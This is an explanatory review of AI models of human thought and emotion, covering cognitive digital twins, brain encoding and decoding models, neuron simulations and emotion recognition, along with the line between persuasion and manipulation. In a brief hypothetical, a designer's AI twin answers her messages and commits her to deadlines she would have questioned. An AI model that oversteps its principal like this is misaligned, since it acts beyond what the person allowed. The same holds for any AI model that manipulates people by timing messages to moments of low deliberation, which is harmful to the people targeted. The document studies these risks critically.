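# AI models of human thought, emotion and public opinion, and the risks of using them to steer people

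## What it means to model a mind and act on the model

A computer model of a mind represents some part of what a person perceives, feels, believes or chooses, and predicts it from data. Neuroscientists build such models from brain scans, psychologists from records of people's choices, and companies from survey answers and other personal data. Journalists and funders tend to call any of them a "digital brain". The models have uses in research and medicine. They also let whoever holds one test messages or images on it, then use the best-scoring one on the person.

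*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026) describes an invented patient, Diego, who is being treated for depression and anxiety in the near future. His clinic has an AI system that draws on his intake questionnaires, therapy transcripts, clinicians' notes, prescriptions, sleep data from a wearable device, calls to a crisis line and patterns of phone use. Diego never uses the system. Before his therapist changes the treatment plan, the care team tries the options on the model. They test whether a direct message about avoidance would motivate him or deepen his shame, and whether bringing in his family would help him keep taking his medication or break his trust. The clinic acts on Diego only after the system has returned predictions, suggested wording and estimates of risk.

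Testing messages on the model first seems like careful medicine, since a message that fails there hurts nobody. But if Diego says that involving his family would do harm, and the model predicts that it would help, the clinic has to decide whether to trust his judgment or the prediction. An insurer with access to the same model could also use it to estimate whether he will stick to his treatment. A similar system already exists in dementia research. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) describes A-CONECT, whose developers train a model on each participant's own conversations and use it to compare ways of talking to that participant.

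### Five meanings of "digital brain"

The phrase covers at least five kinds of model, which differ in what goes in and what comes out.

| Kind of model | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated neurons | Wiring maps, cell properties and equations for electrical signals | The voltage and firing of each simulated cell |
| Encoding model | An image, a sound or a text | The brain activity that a scanner would record |
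| Model of behaviour | A description of a task or a choice | The choice that people tend to make |
| Twin of an individual | Data about one person, and a new question or message | That person's likely answer or reaction |
| Simulated public | Descriptions of many people, and a question or event | A spread of opinions, or a forecast of what a group will do |

Simulations of neurons come closest to a biological copy of a brain. In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, and Japanese partners announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses (the contacts between neurons). The Japanese programme Brain/MINDS presented it as a "digital mouse brain" in *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation Composed of 9 Million Biophysical Neurons* (2025). Nobody has the data to do the same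 for a person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and that researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Predicting what a voter or a patient will do therefore requires another kind of model.

Encoding models leave out most of the biology. Their builders record brain activity while a person or an animal watches or listens, then train a network to reproduce the recordings. Stanford Medicine (2025) announced one such model, of mouse visual cortex, that can predict responses to kinds of image that were not in its training data. Rothschild Hospital Foundation's *The Digital Brain Project* (2026), a press release for a research programme that Meta funds, uses "a digital twin of the human brain" to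 mean a model that, given an image, activates as a human brain would. Meta also calls its own encoding model, TRIBE v2, a digital twin of neural activity. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a larger plan to train a model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. Decoding models do the reverse, using recorded brain activity to infer what a person sees, means or feels.

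A model of behaviour may contain no brain data. Centaur, which BBC Science Focus calls a "digital brain" in *This ‘digital brain’ could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, is a language model tuned on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. A digital twin of an individual adds information about that person. A simulated public usually consists of many synthetic respondents, which are language models instructed to answer a survey as a person of a given description would.

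The word "twin" is also used loosely. In the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, Ruohan Zhang, who led a 2026 review of the field, reserves "digital twin brain" for a model that represents a specific individual and stays connected to that person's brain through new measurements. A model built from the pooled scans of a hundred people would not meet that definition.

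### What makes a model a cognitive digital twin

In engineering, a digital twin is a replica of a machine or process, kept up to date with new data. Engineers also use the term "cognitive digital twin", often for a twin that has some cognitive abilities of its own, such as memory or decision-making. *Building a Cognitive Twin Using a Distributed Cognitive System* (2025) finds no consensus on which abilities count. Bonagiri and colleagues use the term for a model of a person's cognition, and their definition has four parts.

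Such a model is person-specific, meaning that it is meant to represent Diego rather than the average patient. It is typically dynamic, changing as his behaviour, relationships and goals change. It is cognitive because it targets mental states, dispositions or processes, such as memory, attention, belief, emotion, judgement and vulnerability to persuasion, so a digital twin of Diego's heart would not qualify. It also has operational consequences, because somebody uses its outputs to simulate, classify, intervene or delegate. This last condition also covers models that act as a person. Alongside Diego, Bonagiri and colleagues describe Maya, a designer whose twin answers her messages and commits her to deadlines that she would have questioned.

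Some models only partly fit the definition of a cognitive digital twin. A clinic may run a single simulation from old records and never update it, or it may lack data on Diego and use a model of "patients like Diego" instead. Bonagiri and colleagues want both to get the same scrutiny as a full twin once somebody treats the output as a fact about Diego's mind.

A recommender system usually doesn't count as a twin, because it models only a person's preferences among items in one domain, such as which film they will click on or rate highly. A chatbot with memory may store only names and past topics. It comes closer to a twin as it builds a long-term model of users' beliefs, emotional patterns and ways of making decisions, and as its outputs start to shape what they do or how they understand themselves.

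This distinction depends on what people claim about a model and do with it, not on the vendor's label. That seems right for Diego's clinic, but it works less well for systems about which nobody makes a psychological claim. A recommender trained only to lengthen viewing time could learn to offer a certain kind of video late at night, when tired people keep watching, even though none of its variables is named "tiredness". It would not obviously count as a twin, but the viewer might be no better off than if it did.

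### From signal to intervention

Acting on a model of a person takes five steps: collect signals, infer a state, predict a response, choose an intervention and observe the result. In Diego's clinic, the signals include his sleep data and therapy transcripts. The system might infer from these that he is ashamed and withdrawn. It then predicts how he would react to each of several messages. The therapist sends one, and the clinic sees whether he replies or comes to his next appointment. If the system itself measures the result, adjusts and acts again, it forms a closed loop.

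Few systems carry out all five steps. A phone app that only estimates the risk of depression stops after the inference. An encoding model only predicts, and a campaign that tests slogans on a simulated public can predict and choose without collecting any data on the voters who will read them. A mistake at one step passes to the next, and observing the result is the main chance to catch it, but that depends on what people choose to observe. A clinic that records only whether Diego replied will learn which messages get replies but not which ones help him recover.

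An intervention is fine-grained when somebody uses a model to fit it to a particular person, moment or mental process instead of sending everyone the same thing. There are four distinct grains. The first is the person, where the sender chooses a message according to who will receive it. The second is the moment, where the sender chooses the time, such as an evening when the recipient is lonely. The third is the content, where the sender adjusts the wording, the picture or the order of the arguments. The fourth is the neural circuit, where the sender chooses a stimulus for its effect on activity in a particular part of the brain.

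Some researchers model people at the level of brain activity. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand — and Control — the Brain* describes a 2023 study in which the neuroscientist Martin Schrimpf and colleagues used a model to produce sentences that would raise or suppress activity in a reader's brain. Scans of people reading the sentences confirmed the predictions. Schrimpf said researchers are still far from influencing activity in areas such as decision-making or general memory. A more detailed model doesn't necessarily give more influence over a person, because a sentence can raise activity in someone's brain without changing their mind about anything.

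### Traits, states and what a correlation is worth

The second step in the loop is to infer a state, which personality psychologists distinguish from a trait. A trait is a lasting disposition, such as extraversion, while a state is a passing condition, such as being angry, tired or talkative on a particular afternoon. Psychologists now often treat a trait as a distribution of states, so an extravert is someone who is outgoing more often than other people, though not all the time.

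A person's states vary a great deal from one occasion to the next. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reviews research that repeatedly measured the same people's states corresponding to the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). Differences between people accounted for 18% to 33% of the variation. The rest was variation within each person. Some of that is measurement error, but much of it reflects the situation the person is in. A model of Diego's traits may therefore describe him well in general but fail to predict how he feels tonight.

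Researchers usually measure how good such a model is with a correlation. For two sets of numbers x and y, the correlation r is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, and it is 0 when a straight-line fit on x doesn't help predict y. To test digital twins of individuals, researchers ask many people and their twins the same question, then correlate the two sets of answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) did this for 164 outcomes in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* and found an average correlation of 0.197, which they compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

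*Meaningful Associations Redux* explains that squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one variable that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.20 therefore accounts for 4% of the variance between people and leaves 96% unexplained. If the answers follow a bell curve, the twins will correctly identify which of two randomly chosen people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Trait measures predict a single moment about as well. In the research behind *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life*, one report of how extraverted a person is being at that moment correlates at 0.21 with that person's trait extraversion.

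Accuracy is a different measure and can look much better. Peng and colleagues divide the average gap between person and twin by the length of the scale, then subtract the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. Their twins averaged 0.748, but random answers scored 0.629. A model that gave everyone the same middling answer could score well on this measure and would be useless for telling Diego from the next patient.

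Weak correlations can still matter. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* works through the textbook case of aspirin and heart attacks, where the correlation is only 0.034, yet aspirin lowered the risk from an estimated 1.71% to 0.93%, a cut of nearly half. Someone sending messages to a million people may likewise benefit from a model that is wrong about most of them, but the same model is poor evidence for a clinic deciding about one patient.

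### Prediction without explanation

A model can predict what people do without working the way their minds do. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make one up, because the diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. They call a model that only matches outputs a simulation, and one that also reproduces the internal causes an emulation. The psychologist Samuel Forbes made a similar objection to Centaur in BBC Science Focus, comparing it to a robot cellist from which one could learn nothing about how a human cellist plays. Schrimpf accepts that he and his colleagues may not understand the internal mechanisms of the models they build, and regards this approach as a bet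 on what will prove most useful.

A model may forecast behaviour well without explaining it. Intervening is harder, because it requires knowing what would happen if somebody did something new. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine a system that correctly predicts missed appointments from unreliable transport but labels what it has found "low motivation". This is a failure of construct validity, meaning that the measure does not capture the mental property it is named after. A clinic that trusts the label will send encouraging messages to a patient who needs a lift. The clinic could discover the mistake by trying both and comparing attendance, so a good record of results can partly substitute for an explanation, but getting that record would mean experimenting on patients.

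### Persuasion, nudging, manipulation and coercion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change a belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Nudging changes how the options are arranged, and coercion forcibly restricts them. Diego's therapist persuades him rationally by explaining what avoidance does to anxiety, and nudges him by booking the next session unless he cancels. The therapist would be manipulating him by waiting until he is exhausted and then pressing him to agree, and coercing him by threatening him with the loss of all treatment.

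*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) draws the line differently, reserving "persuasion" for open appeals to conscious deliberation, which excludes manipulation. That difference is mostly a matter of wording, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers also disagree about how to recognise harmful manipulation in practice. One popular test is whether the influence bypasses reason. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that this test catches guilt-tripping but misses charm and peer pressure, which can be manipulative without seeming to bypass reason.

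Models of individuals make it harder to tell rational persuasion from manipulation. Every sentence in a message can be true and relevant, as in rational persuasion, while the sender manipulates Diego by choosing that message and that hour because the model predicted he would not think it over. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation always does process harm, because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation, but does outcome harm only if it works and leaves the person worse off. A therapist who gets Diego to take a medicine he needs by sending a message when he is least likely to think it over does process harm but no outcome harm.

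## Predicting brain activity and reading it

A researcher can study how a film affects people's brains by scanning volunteers while they watch it, or avoid the cost of the scans by using an encoding model to predict the brain activity. Decoding models work in the other direction, using brain activity to infer what a person is seeing or hearing. Both kinds of model have improved a great deal in the past few years, but working out what somebody feels or will choose from their brain activity requires a further inference.

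### How TRIBE v2 predicts a scan

TRIBE v2, which Meta released in March 2026, predicts the results of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, not the electrical signals of neurons. These changes follow neural activity because active tissue draws in more blood. They peak about five seconds after their trigger, and each measurement combines the responses of a very large number of cells. A scan can therefore show that a region responded to a scene, but not the order in which its neurons fired.

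The model first uses three existing AI models, one each for video, sound and text, to turn a film or podcast into lists of numbers, called features, that summarise its content twice a second (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*). The video model works from the preceding four seconds of footage, and the text model from the current word and the 1,024 before it. The researchers keep these three models frozen, meaning that training on brain data doesn't change them.

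A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then combines the features across time and across the three media, in 100-second windows. The final layer predicts one value per second for each of 20,484 points on the cortex (the brain's outer layer) and 8,802 in deeper structures. Because the blood response is slow, the researchers pair each scan with the stimulus from five seconds earlier.

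The final layer has separate weights for each person in the training data, because the same scene produces different brain activity in different people. It also has one shared set, which the researchers trained by using it in place of the personal weights a tenth of the time. With the shared set, the model can predict activity in people who weren't in the training data.

Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a dataset of more than 700 volunteers. The dataset contains 1,117.7 hours of scans from 720 people, but only 25 of them supplied the training data. Four of those 25 watched six seasons of *Friends* and several films, and their scans make up 268.7 of the 451.6 training hours. Scans from the other 695 people were used to test whether the model works on people it wasn't trained on.

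### Why the average brain is easier to predict

On the best of the four test datasets, from the Human Connectome Project, the model's predictions correlate with the group's average response at nearly 0.4. d'Ascoli and colleagues compare this with how well individual volunteers' scans match the group average, and the model's correlation is about twice the median volunteer's. The model therefore estimates the average better than a typical volunteer's scan does, but this doesn't mean it represents people's brains better than their own scans do, because the average is much easier to predict than an individual's response.

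Suppose, for example, that a tenth of the variance in each person's signal is a response everybody shares, and the rest is noise and personal differences that are unrelated from one person to the next. A model that predicted the shared part perfectly would correlate with one person's scan at √0.1, or 0.32. Averaging the scans of 100 people would cancel out most of the noise and personal differences, so the same model would correlate with the average at 0.96. A single volunteer's scan would correlate with that average at about 0.30. The model's correlation would be about three times the typical volunteer's, even though the model contained no information about how the volunteers differ.

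By that standard 0.4 is respectable, but it accounts for only about 16% of the variance in the average response. Scores for individuals are lower. An earlier version of TRIBE won a 2025 competition among 263 teams to predict four people's brain scans, with a mean correlation of 0.21. Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the scans, which no model could predict.

The researchers also adjusted the model to each test volunteer, using half of that person's data, at most an hour. Predictions improved in all four datasets, and were two to four times as accurate as those of a simple linear model trained from scratch on the same person. A modest amount of scanning therefore captures some individual differences. Because this method requires scanning the person, it is an unlikely way to model people covertly.

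More data would improve accuracy, which rose with the logarithm of the training hours per person and showed no plateau. Each doubling of the data adds about the same amount, so going from 40 hours to 80 brings roughly the same gain as going from 20 to 40. Accuracy can keep improving this way for a long time, but each further gain of the same size takes more scanner time.

### Experiments on the model

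TRIBE v2 is meant to let neuroscientists try out experiments before they pay for scans. d'Ascoli and colleagues repeated several classic experiments on the model. They gave it pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words, one second at a time, and compared the predicted activity with real results from another project. The model identified the regions that neuroscientists already associate with each category. It also predicted more activity in the left half of the brain for sentences than for lists of words, as real scans show.

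TRIBE v2's predictions lack other basic features of the brain. In a real brain, neighbouring patches of visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, and the left half of the brain handles what appears on the right. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, found neither pattern in the model's predictions. The model also failed to reproduce the map of sound frequencies in auditory cortex. The test tones covered five octaves, but the preferred frequencies that Strawa fitted to the predictions varied by only 0.14 octaves. The model did better on motion. Of the 1% of points predicted to respond most strongly to moving dots, 22% lay in the brain's known motion area, which makes up 0.42% of the cortex.

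The visual failure arises because Meta's researchers save memory by averaging the video features over the whole frame, which discards the information about where things are. They had expected this to hurt predictions in early visual areas. The failure with sound is harder to explain, because the audio features are not averaged in this way. Strawa suggests that training mostly on speech and film sound may be responsible. The model may be useful for testing whether a clip with a face produces a different response from one without, but it is no use for testing what happens when the face moves from the left of the screen to the right.

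Meta published the model's weights and code under a licence that excludes commercial use. Anyone who downloads them can search for stimuli that should activate a chosen brain region. Developers have already built advertising tools on the model.

### Simulated neurons fitted to a scan

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai has simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, whereas TRIBE v2 contains nothing that resembles a neuron. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses running on 14,012 graphics processors. Simulating one second of brain activity takes between 65 and 119 seconds, depending on how often the neurons fire.

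Each simulated neuron is simple. Its voltage V follows the equation

C dV/dt = −g(V − V₀) + I

where C is the capacitance of the cell membrane, g is the rate at which charge leaks out, V₀ is the voltage towards which the cell drifts when left alone, and I is the total current from other neurons, background noise and outside stimulation. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Scans of one person, the paper's corresponding author, determined how many neurons to put in each place and how likely different places were to connect.

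The researchers estimated the strengths of the synapses using data assimilation, a method that weather forecasters use to keep a simulation in line with observations. They ran the network for a moment, converted its firing into a predicted fMRI signal, compared that with the real scan, adjusted the synapses to reduce the difference, and moved on to the next moment. Because they couldn't fit trillions of synapses one by one, they estimated a distribution of strengths for each type of neuron in each voxel, one of the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. They did this on a network of 200 million neurons, then drew the strengths for the full network of 86 billion from the same distributions.

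The number of neurons in the model measures computing power, not how much anyone knows about this particular brain. The scan divides the cortex into 19,570 voxels, so each voxel's single signal stands for about 830,000 neurons. A great many arrangements of those neurons would produce the same signal. *Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states*, a related Fudan paper, acknowledges that nobody can observe a living person's whole brain at the level of neurons and synapses, so there is no way to check which arrangement is right.

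With the person at rest, the simulated and real signals correlated at 0.93. This is much higher than any correlation TRIBE v2 achieves, but TRIBE v2 predicts scans that were not used in its training, while data assimilation adjusts the simulation to the same scan that the researchers then compare it with. The high correlation therefore shows that data assimilation can fit a scan.

In a second, more demanding experiment, the same person looked at pictures and rated how pleasant each one was, from 0 to 10, over 30 trials. Lu and colleagues adjusted the simulation to match the recorded activity in primary visual cortex and let the signal spread through the rest of the network. Simulated and real activity then correlated at 0.53 on average across the brain, and at about 0.36 in the brainstem and the regions below the cortex. They also trained a formula to predict the ratings from the person's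 real brain activity. When they applied it to the simulated activity, its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.575.

The result is interesting, but it comes from one person and 30 pictures, and the same 30 ratings were apparently used both to train the formula and to test it. The simulation's input is a recording made while the person looks at a picture, rather than the picture itself, so it can't predict how that person will rate a new picture before they see it. Lu and colleagues also list as a limitation that the simulation's synapses don't change with experience, which means it can't model someone coming to believe something because of a message.

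### What a simulated intervention leaves open

Researchers can change something inside a simulation of neurons and observe the effect, which they can't do with TRIBE v2. *Digital Twin Brain simulation and manipulation of a functional brain network* (2026) uses this approach to study mental illness. It built digital twins of many individuals' brains and raised or lowered the strength of their excitatory and inhibitory synapses. The same change had different effects in different twins, and the pattern of a twin's responses predicted how that person's symptoms later developed. Separate scans of people who had taken a drug matched the prediction that the response depends on the state of the network beforehand.

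The drug scans are the most valuable part because they compare a simulated change with a real one. They show how a brain network responds to a drug, but not whether the drug helps the patient. The symptom forecasts don't show this either. A twin may respond unusually because the patient is severely ill, and severely ill people may have a worse year whatever treatment they receive. To show that the twin can be used to choose treatments, doctors would have to use it to choose treatment for some patients and not for others, then compare how the two groups fare.

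*Digital Twin Brain* describes a separate Japanese model that has the same name but doesn't simulate neurons. It uses a map of which brain regions are active together while a person rests to set up a small network that performs psychological tasks as that person would. According to *A digital copy of your brain that predicts how you think* (2026), a news report on the work, the model predicted over 90% of choices among 228 participants. That figure, like the accuracy scores of survey twins, may mostly reflect what people have in common. The researchers also calculated which changes in a person's brain connections would alter emotional responses or mental speed, but nobody has made those changes in a real brain.

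*The coming decade of digital brain research* argues that a model has to be anatomically adequate and functionally comprehensive before it can predict the effects of interventions such as drugs or brain stimulation. Neither of these models meets that standard yet. Both simulate changes to synapses or connections, so we would learn little from even a perfect result about how an argument or an advertisement affects someone.

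### Reading language from scans

Most recent work on decoding concerns language. In their survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) group decoders by whether the person is speaking or trying to speak, imagining speech, or hearing or reading someone else's words. They also note that a decoder's text may be an exact transcript, a paraphrase or a choice from a short list. A headline about "reading thoughts" could refer to any combination of these.

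The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words that a decoder gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words in the true sentence. Zero is perfect, and the rate can exceed 100% because of insertions.

In 2022 Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin reconstructed continuous language from fMRI. In their method, a language model proposes continuations of a sentence, an encoding model predicts the brain activity each would cause, and the decoder keeps those that best match the scan. Each participant spent 16 hours in the scanner to provide training data. Matuschak, in notes on *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, gives the word error rate as 0.92 to 0.94 but considers this misleading, because the decoder is meant to recover the gist of what someone hears or imagines, not the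 wording. That seems fair, since a paraphrase can get nearly every word wrong and still reveal the subject of a private thought, but an error rate this high also seems to rule out using the output as a reliable record of what a person said.

The team also found that participants could keep the decoder from reconstructing a recording by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story while it played. Training the decoder required their cooperation too, and a person who doesn't want to take part can ruin an fMRI scan by moving.

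### Implants and inner speech

Electrodes in the brain pick up far clearer signals. Surgeons have implanted them in people who can no longer speak intelligibly because of paralysis, and decoders turn activity in the speech areas into text as the person tries to talk. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported decoding 62 words a minute from a 125,000-word vocabulary, with a word error rate of 23.8%. According to *LibriBrain* (2025), the best such systems have since brought the error rate below 5%.

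Trying to speak is tiring for someone with paralysis, so researchers would like to decode words that the user only imagines saying. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) decoded this imagined speech in real time with three participants. They trained the decoders on up to an hour of inner speech from each participant and earlier recordings of attempted speech. Word error rates were 14% to 33% with a 50-word vocabulary, and 26% to 54% for the two participants who tried a 125,000-word vocabulary.

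The participants in those tests were repeating sentences in their heads on request, but Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that nobody had asked for. One participant had to remember a sequence of three arrows, and the researchers could decode each direction better than chance, probably because she was silently repeating "up, right, up" to herself. Two others counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers rose as they counted. But when the researchers asked participants to think about something like a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish, and nobody has yet decoded complete, intelligible sentences from free thought.

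A decoder trained only on attempted speech also picked up inner speech at better than chance, so an implant could in principle reveal words that its user meant to keep private. Kunz and colleagues tested two remedies. The first trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence, and it worked on recorded data. The decoder can tell the two apart because attempted speech carries a signal, apparently of the intention to move, that inner speech lacks. The second kept the decoder locked until the user thought of a keyword, and in one participant it responded correctly 98.75% of the time.

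Both remedies protect users from accidents, but they are software features that someone who controls the decoder could switch off. A user could still try to think in pictures. The signal was weaker when the participant who remembered the arrows used a visual strategy instead of a verbal one. It is unknown whether people could keep that up against a determined operator.

### Decoding without surgery

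The alternatives to fMRI that don't require an implant are magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields around the head, and electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. Both are much faster than fMRI, but their signals are weak and blurred. When *LibriBrain* appeared in June 2025, no complete system of this kind had a word error rate below 100%.

Easier tasks gave better results. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) describes a Meta system that decodes sentences as people type them. It got 32% of characters wrong with MEG (19% for the best participant) and 67% with EEG. Because typing involves finger movements, this is closer to decoding movement than thought. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* describes a decoder for words that people heard or read. It picked the right word from 50 options 20% of the time, compared with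 39.5% for an earlier implant.

Much of that second result may not have come from brain activity. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) identified a flaw in how such decoders receive their data. The method cuts the recording into three-second windows, one starting at each word, and processes all the windows in a sentence together. By lining up the overlap between neighbouring windows, a network can work out how much time passed between two words, and so roughly how long the first one lasted. Duration alone narrows down the possible words, since "the" is much shorter than most.

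To test how much the overlap between windows helped the decoder, the researchers replaced the brain recordings with artificial signals that contained no information about the words. The decoder scored 22.0% on these signals, against 22.3% on real recordings. When they removed the overlap from the artificial signals, the score fell to 5.8%. A decoder that handled each window of real recordings separately, and so couldn't use the overlap, scored 9.5%.

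The correction helped because the corrected guesses about single words combine well with each other and with a language model. On everyday sentences that a patient might need, Jayalath and Parker Jones reached a word error rate of 65.6% from one recording of each word and 36.6% from five. The test conditions made decoding easier, since the vocabulary had only 92 words, the participant had listened to about 80 hours of speech in the scanner, and the decoder received the starting time of every word and the number of words in the sentence. An experimenter who plays an audiobook has that timing and word count, but nobody has them for a private thought. Recording the same thought five times would also require the person's cooperation.

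The most recent result comes from the company Uploading. In *Technical Report on RUNE*, Yang and Duan (2026) report that their decoder's ten best guesses include the right word 64.12% of the time, about 17 percentage points better than an earlier system. Some of the gain came from correcting errors in how that system was trained and evaluated. Decoders are clearly improving, but a list of ten candidates for each word is still some way from a readable sentence.

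### From activity to a thought, a feeling or a choice

D'Ascoli and colleagues found that TRIBE v2 predicts more activity in the temporo-parietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain, for sentences about emotional pain than for sentences about physical pain. The model also predicts more activity there for ordinary sentences than for lists of unconnected words. If it predicted strong activity there for a charity's new advertisement, that alone wouldn't show that the advertisement will move people, because the region may be responding to sadness or only to the script making sense.

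Neuroscientists call this step, from activity in a region to a mental state, reverse inference. Experiments usually establish the opposite, that a given mental state tends to produce activity in a region. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(feeling | activity) = P(activity | feeling) × P(feeling) / P(activity)

Suppose the region is active in 80% of the moments when viewers feel emotional pain and in 40% of all other moments, and that they feel such pain 10% of the time. Seeing activity there then raises the probability of emotional pain from 10% to only about 18%. The inference is strong when a region responds to one thing and little else, but few regions that matter for feelings or decisions are that selective. Looking at the pattern across many regions helps, but the same formula still applies.

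Another difficulty with predicted activity is that TRIBE v2 calculates it from the advertisement, so the result is the same whether the viewer has just lost a parent or is half asleep. Weights fitted to one person describe how that person's brain usually responds, which is closer to a trait than a state. The model also has no output for behaviour, which d'Ascoli and colleagues regard as a fundamental limitation because the model treats the brain as a passive observer.

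A better approach is to record what people say or do and train a model to predict that from their brain activity. The Fudan group did this on a small scale with its picture ratings. This replaces an assumption about what activity in a brain region means with a testable prediction, though only for the question that people answered. A formula that predicts how pleasant a picture seems may be useless for predicting whether the viewer will give money. A charity that has real donations to train on should also check whether the brain data improve the forecast at all, because a model that uses only the advertisement and past donations might do just as well.

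Decoded words need interpretation too. Kunz and colleagues found that hearing a word, reading it and imagining it produce similar patterns in the same parts of motor cortex. If a decoder picks up the words "I quit", the person may have decided to resign, or may be remembering a line from a film or listening to a colleague.

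## Inferring emotion and personality from faces, voices, text and phones

Most systems that infer emotion or personality use facial movements, tone of voice, written messages, or device records of location, sleep and phone use, rather than brain data. Companies and clinics can collect these signals far more cheaply than brain scans, and often without the person having to do anything.

Developers collect many examples of a signal, label each one and train a model to predict the label. The label may be a self-report, such as a person's account of how they feel or their answers to a personality questionnaire. It may also be an observer's rating of what the person feels, or a clinician's diagnosis. In many studies of faces, it is the emotion that an experimenter asked the person to act out. A model trained on observer ratings learns how a face or voice comes across to other people, so it can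 predict those ratings very well and still be poor at telling what the person feels.

### Recognising an expression

For years, software has recognized posed facial expressions as well as people do. *Overconfident, but angry at least* cites a test in which FaceReader, a commercial program, correctly named 88% of the expressions in two standard sets of pictures, compared with 85% for people. In *Real-Time Emotion Recognition Performance of Mobile Devices*, a method using Apple's face-tracking software was right 68% of the time about which emotion participants had been told to display, while three human raters averaged 59%.

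General-purpose vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, have caught up on a harder task. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark of 2,500 portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. The benchmark's creators had concluded that such models did little better than guess. Much of the failure came from their prompt, which required exactly 25 emotions for every face. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with that prompt and 0.432 with one that didn't specify a number. These scores are weighted kappas, where 0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more than small ones.

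Hallmen and colleagues then asked eleven openly available models one yes-or-no question per emotion and used the probability of "yes" as the rating. On the five emotions where the experts agreed most, agreement between two experts was 0.468. Agreement between the models and individual experts averaged 0.553, and all eleven models scored above 0.468. The average of three experts' ratings set a tougher standard, predicting the fourth expert's ratings at 0.563, and only one model did better.

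The portraits in this benchmark are AI-generated, so there are no real feelings behind the expressions. The models matched the experts at judging which emotions a face appears to show, but the experts themselves hardly agreed on most of the 40 emotions. Their average agreement across all 40 was 0.202.

Models did worse in other tests. *Chehre* (2026) asked models to pick the label that viewers had chosen most often for each of 2,111 videos of facial expressions. GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored about 0.43, where 1 is perfect. In *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, the best of three models recognised 85% of positive gestures but only 59% of negative ones, while people recognised 76% and 77%. The opposite bias would be better in a clinic, where overlooking distress is usually the more serious mistake.

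Many of these tests also involve very few people. *Facial Emotion Recognition of 16 Distinct Emotions From Smartphone Videos* tested its model on 3,018 videos of only 13 people, all of them White women aged 18 to 24.

### Whether a face reveals a feeling

A company that sells software as an emotion detector for faces has to assume that people who feel an emotion make a particular face, and seldom make that face when they don't feel it. Microsoft once advertised a service that would detect the feelings of people in videos, on the grounds that people everywhere express emotions with the same faces. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the evidence for this assumption in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and rejected it.

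Inferring emotion from a facial expression depends on reliability and specificity. For anger, reliability means that angry people usually scowl, and specificity means that people who aren't angry seldom do. In a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, the expected expression appeared in 19% of emotional events on average, and in no more than 25% for any single emotion. A system that relied on the expected expression would therefore miss about four in five emotional events. The strength of the expression correlated with the measured emotion at 0.32. Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often the expression appears without the emotion.

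Most of that evidence comes from laboratories, where the emotions may be too mild to show. But outside the laboratory, people with good reason to be happy don't always make the expected face either. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other gave the full smile, with raised cheeks and wrinkled eyes, that psychologists associate with real happiness. Facing an audience predicted the smile better than the winners' reported happiness did.

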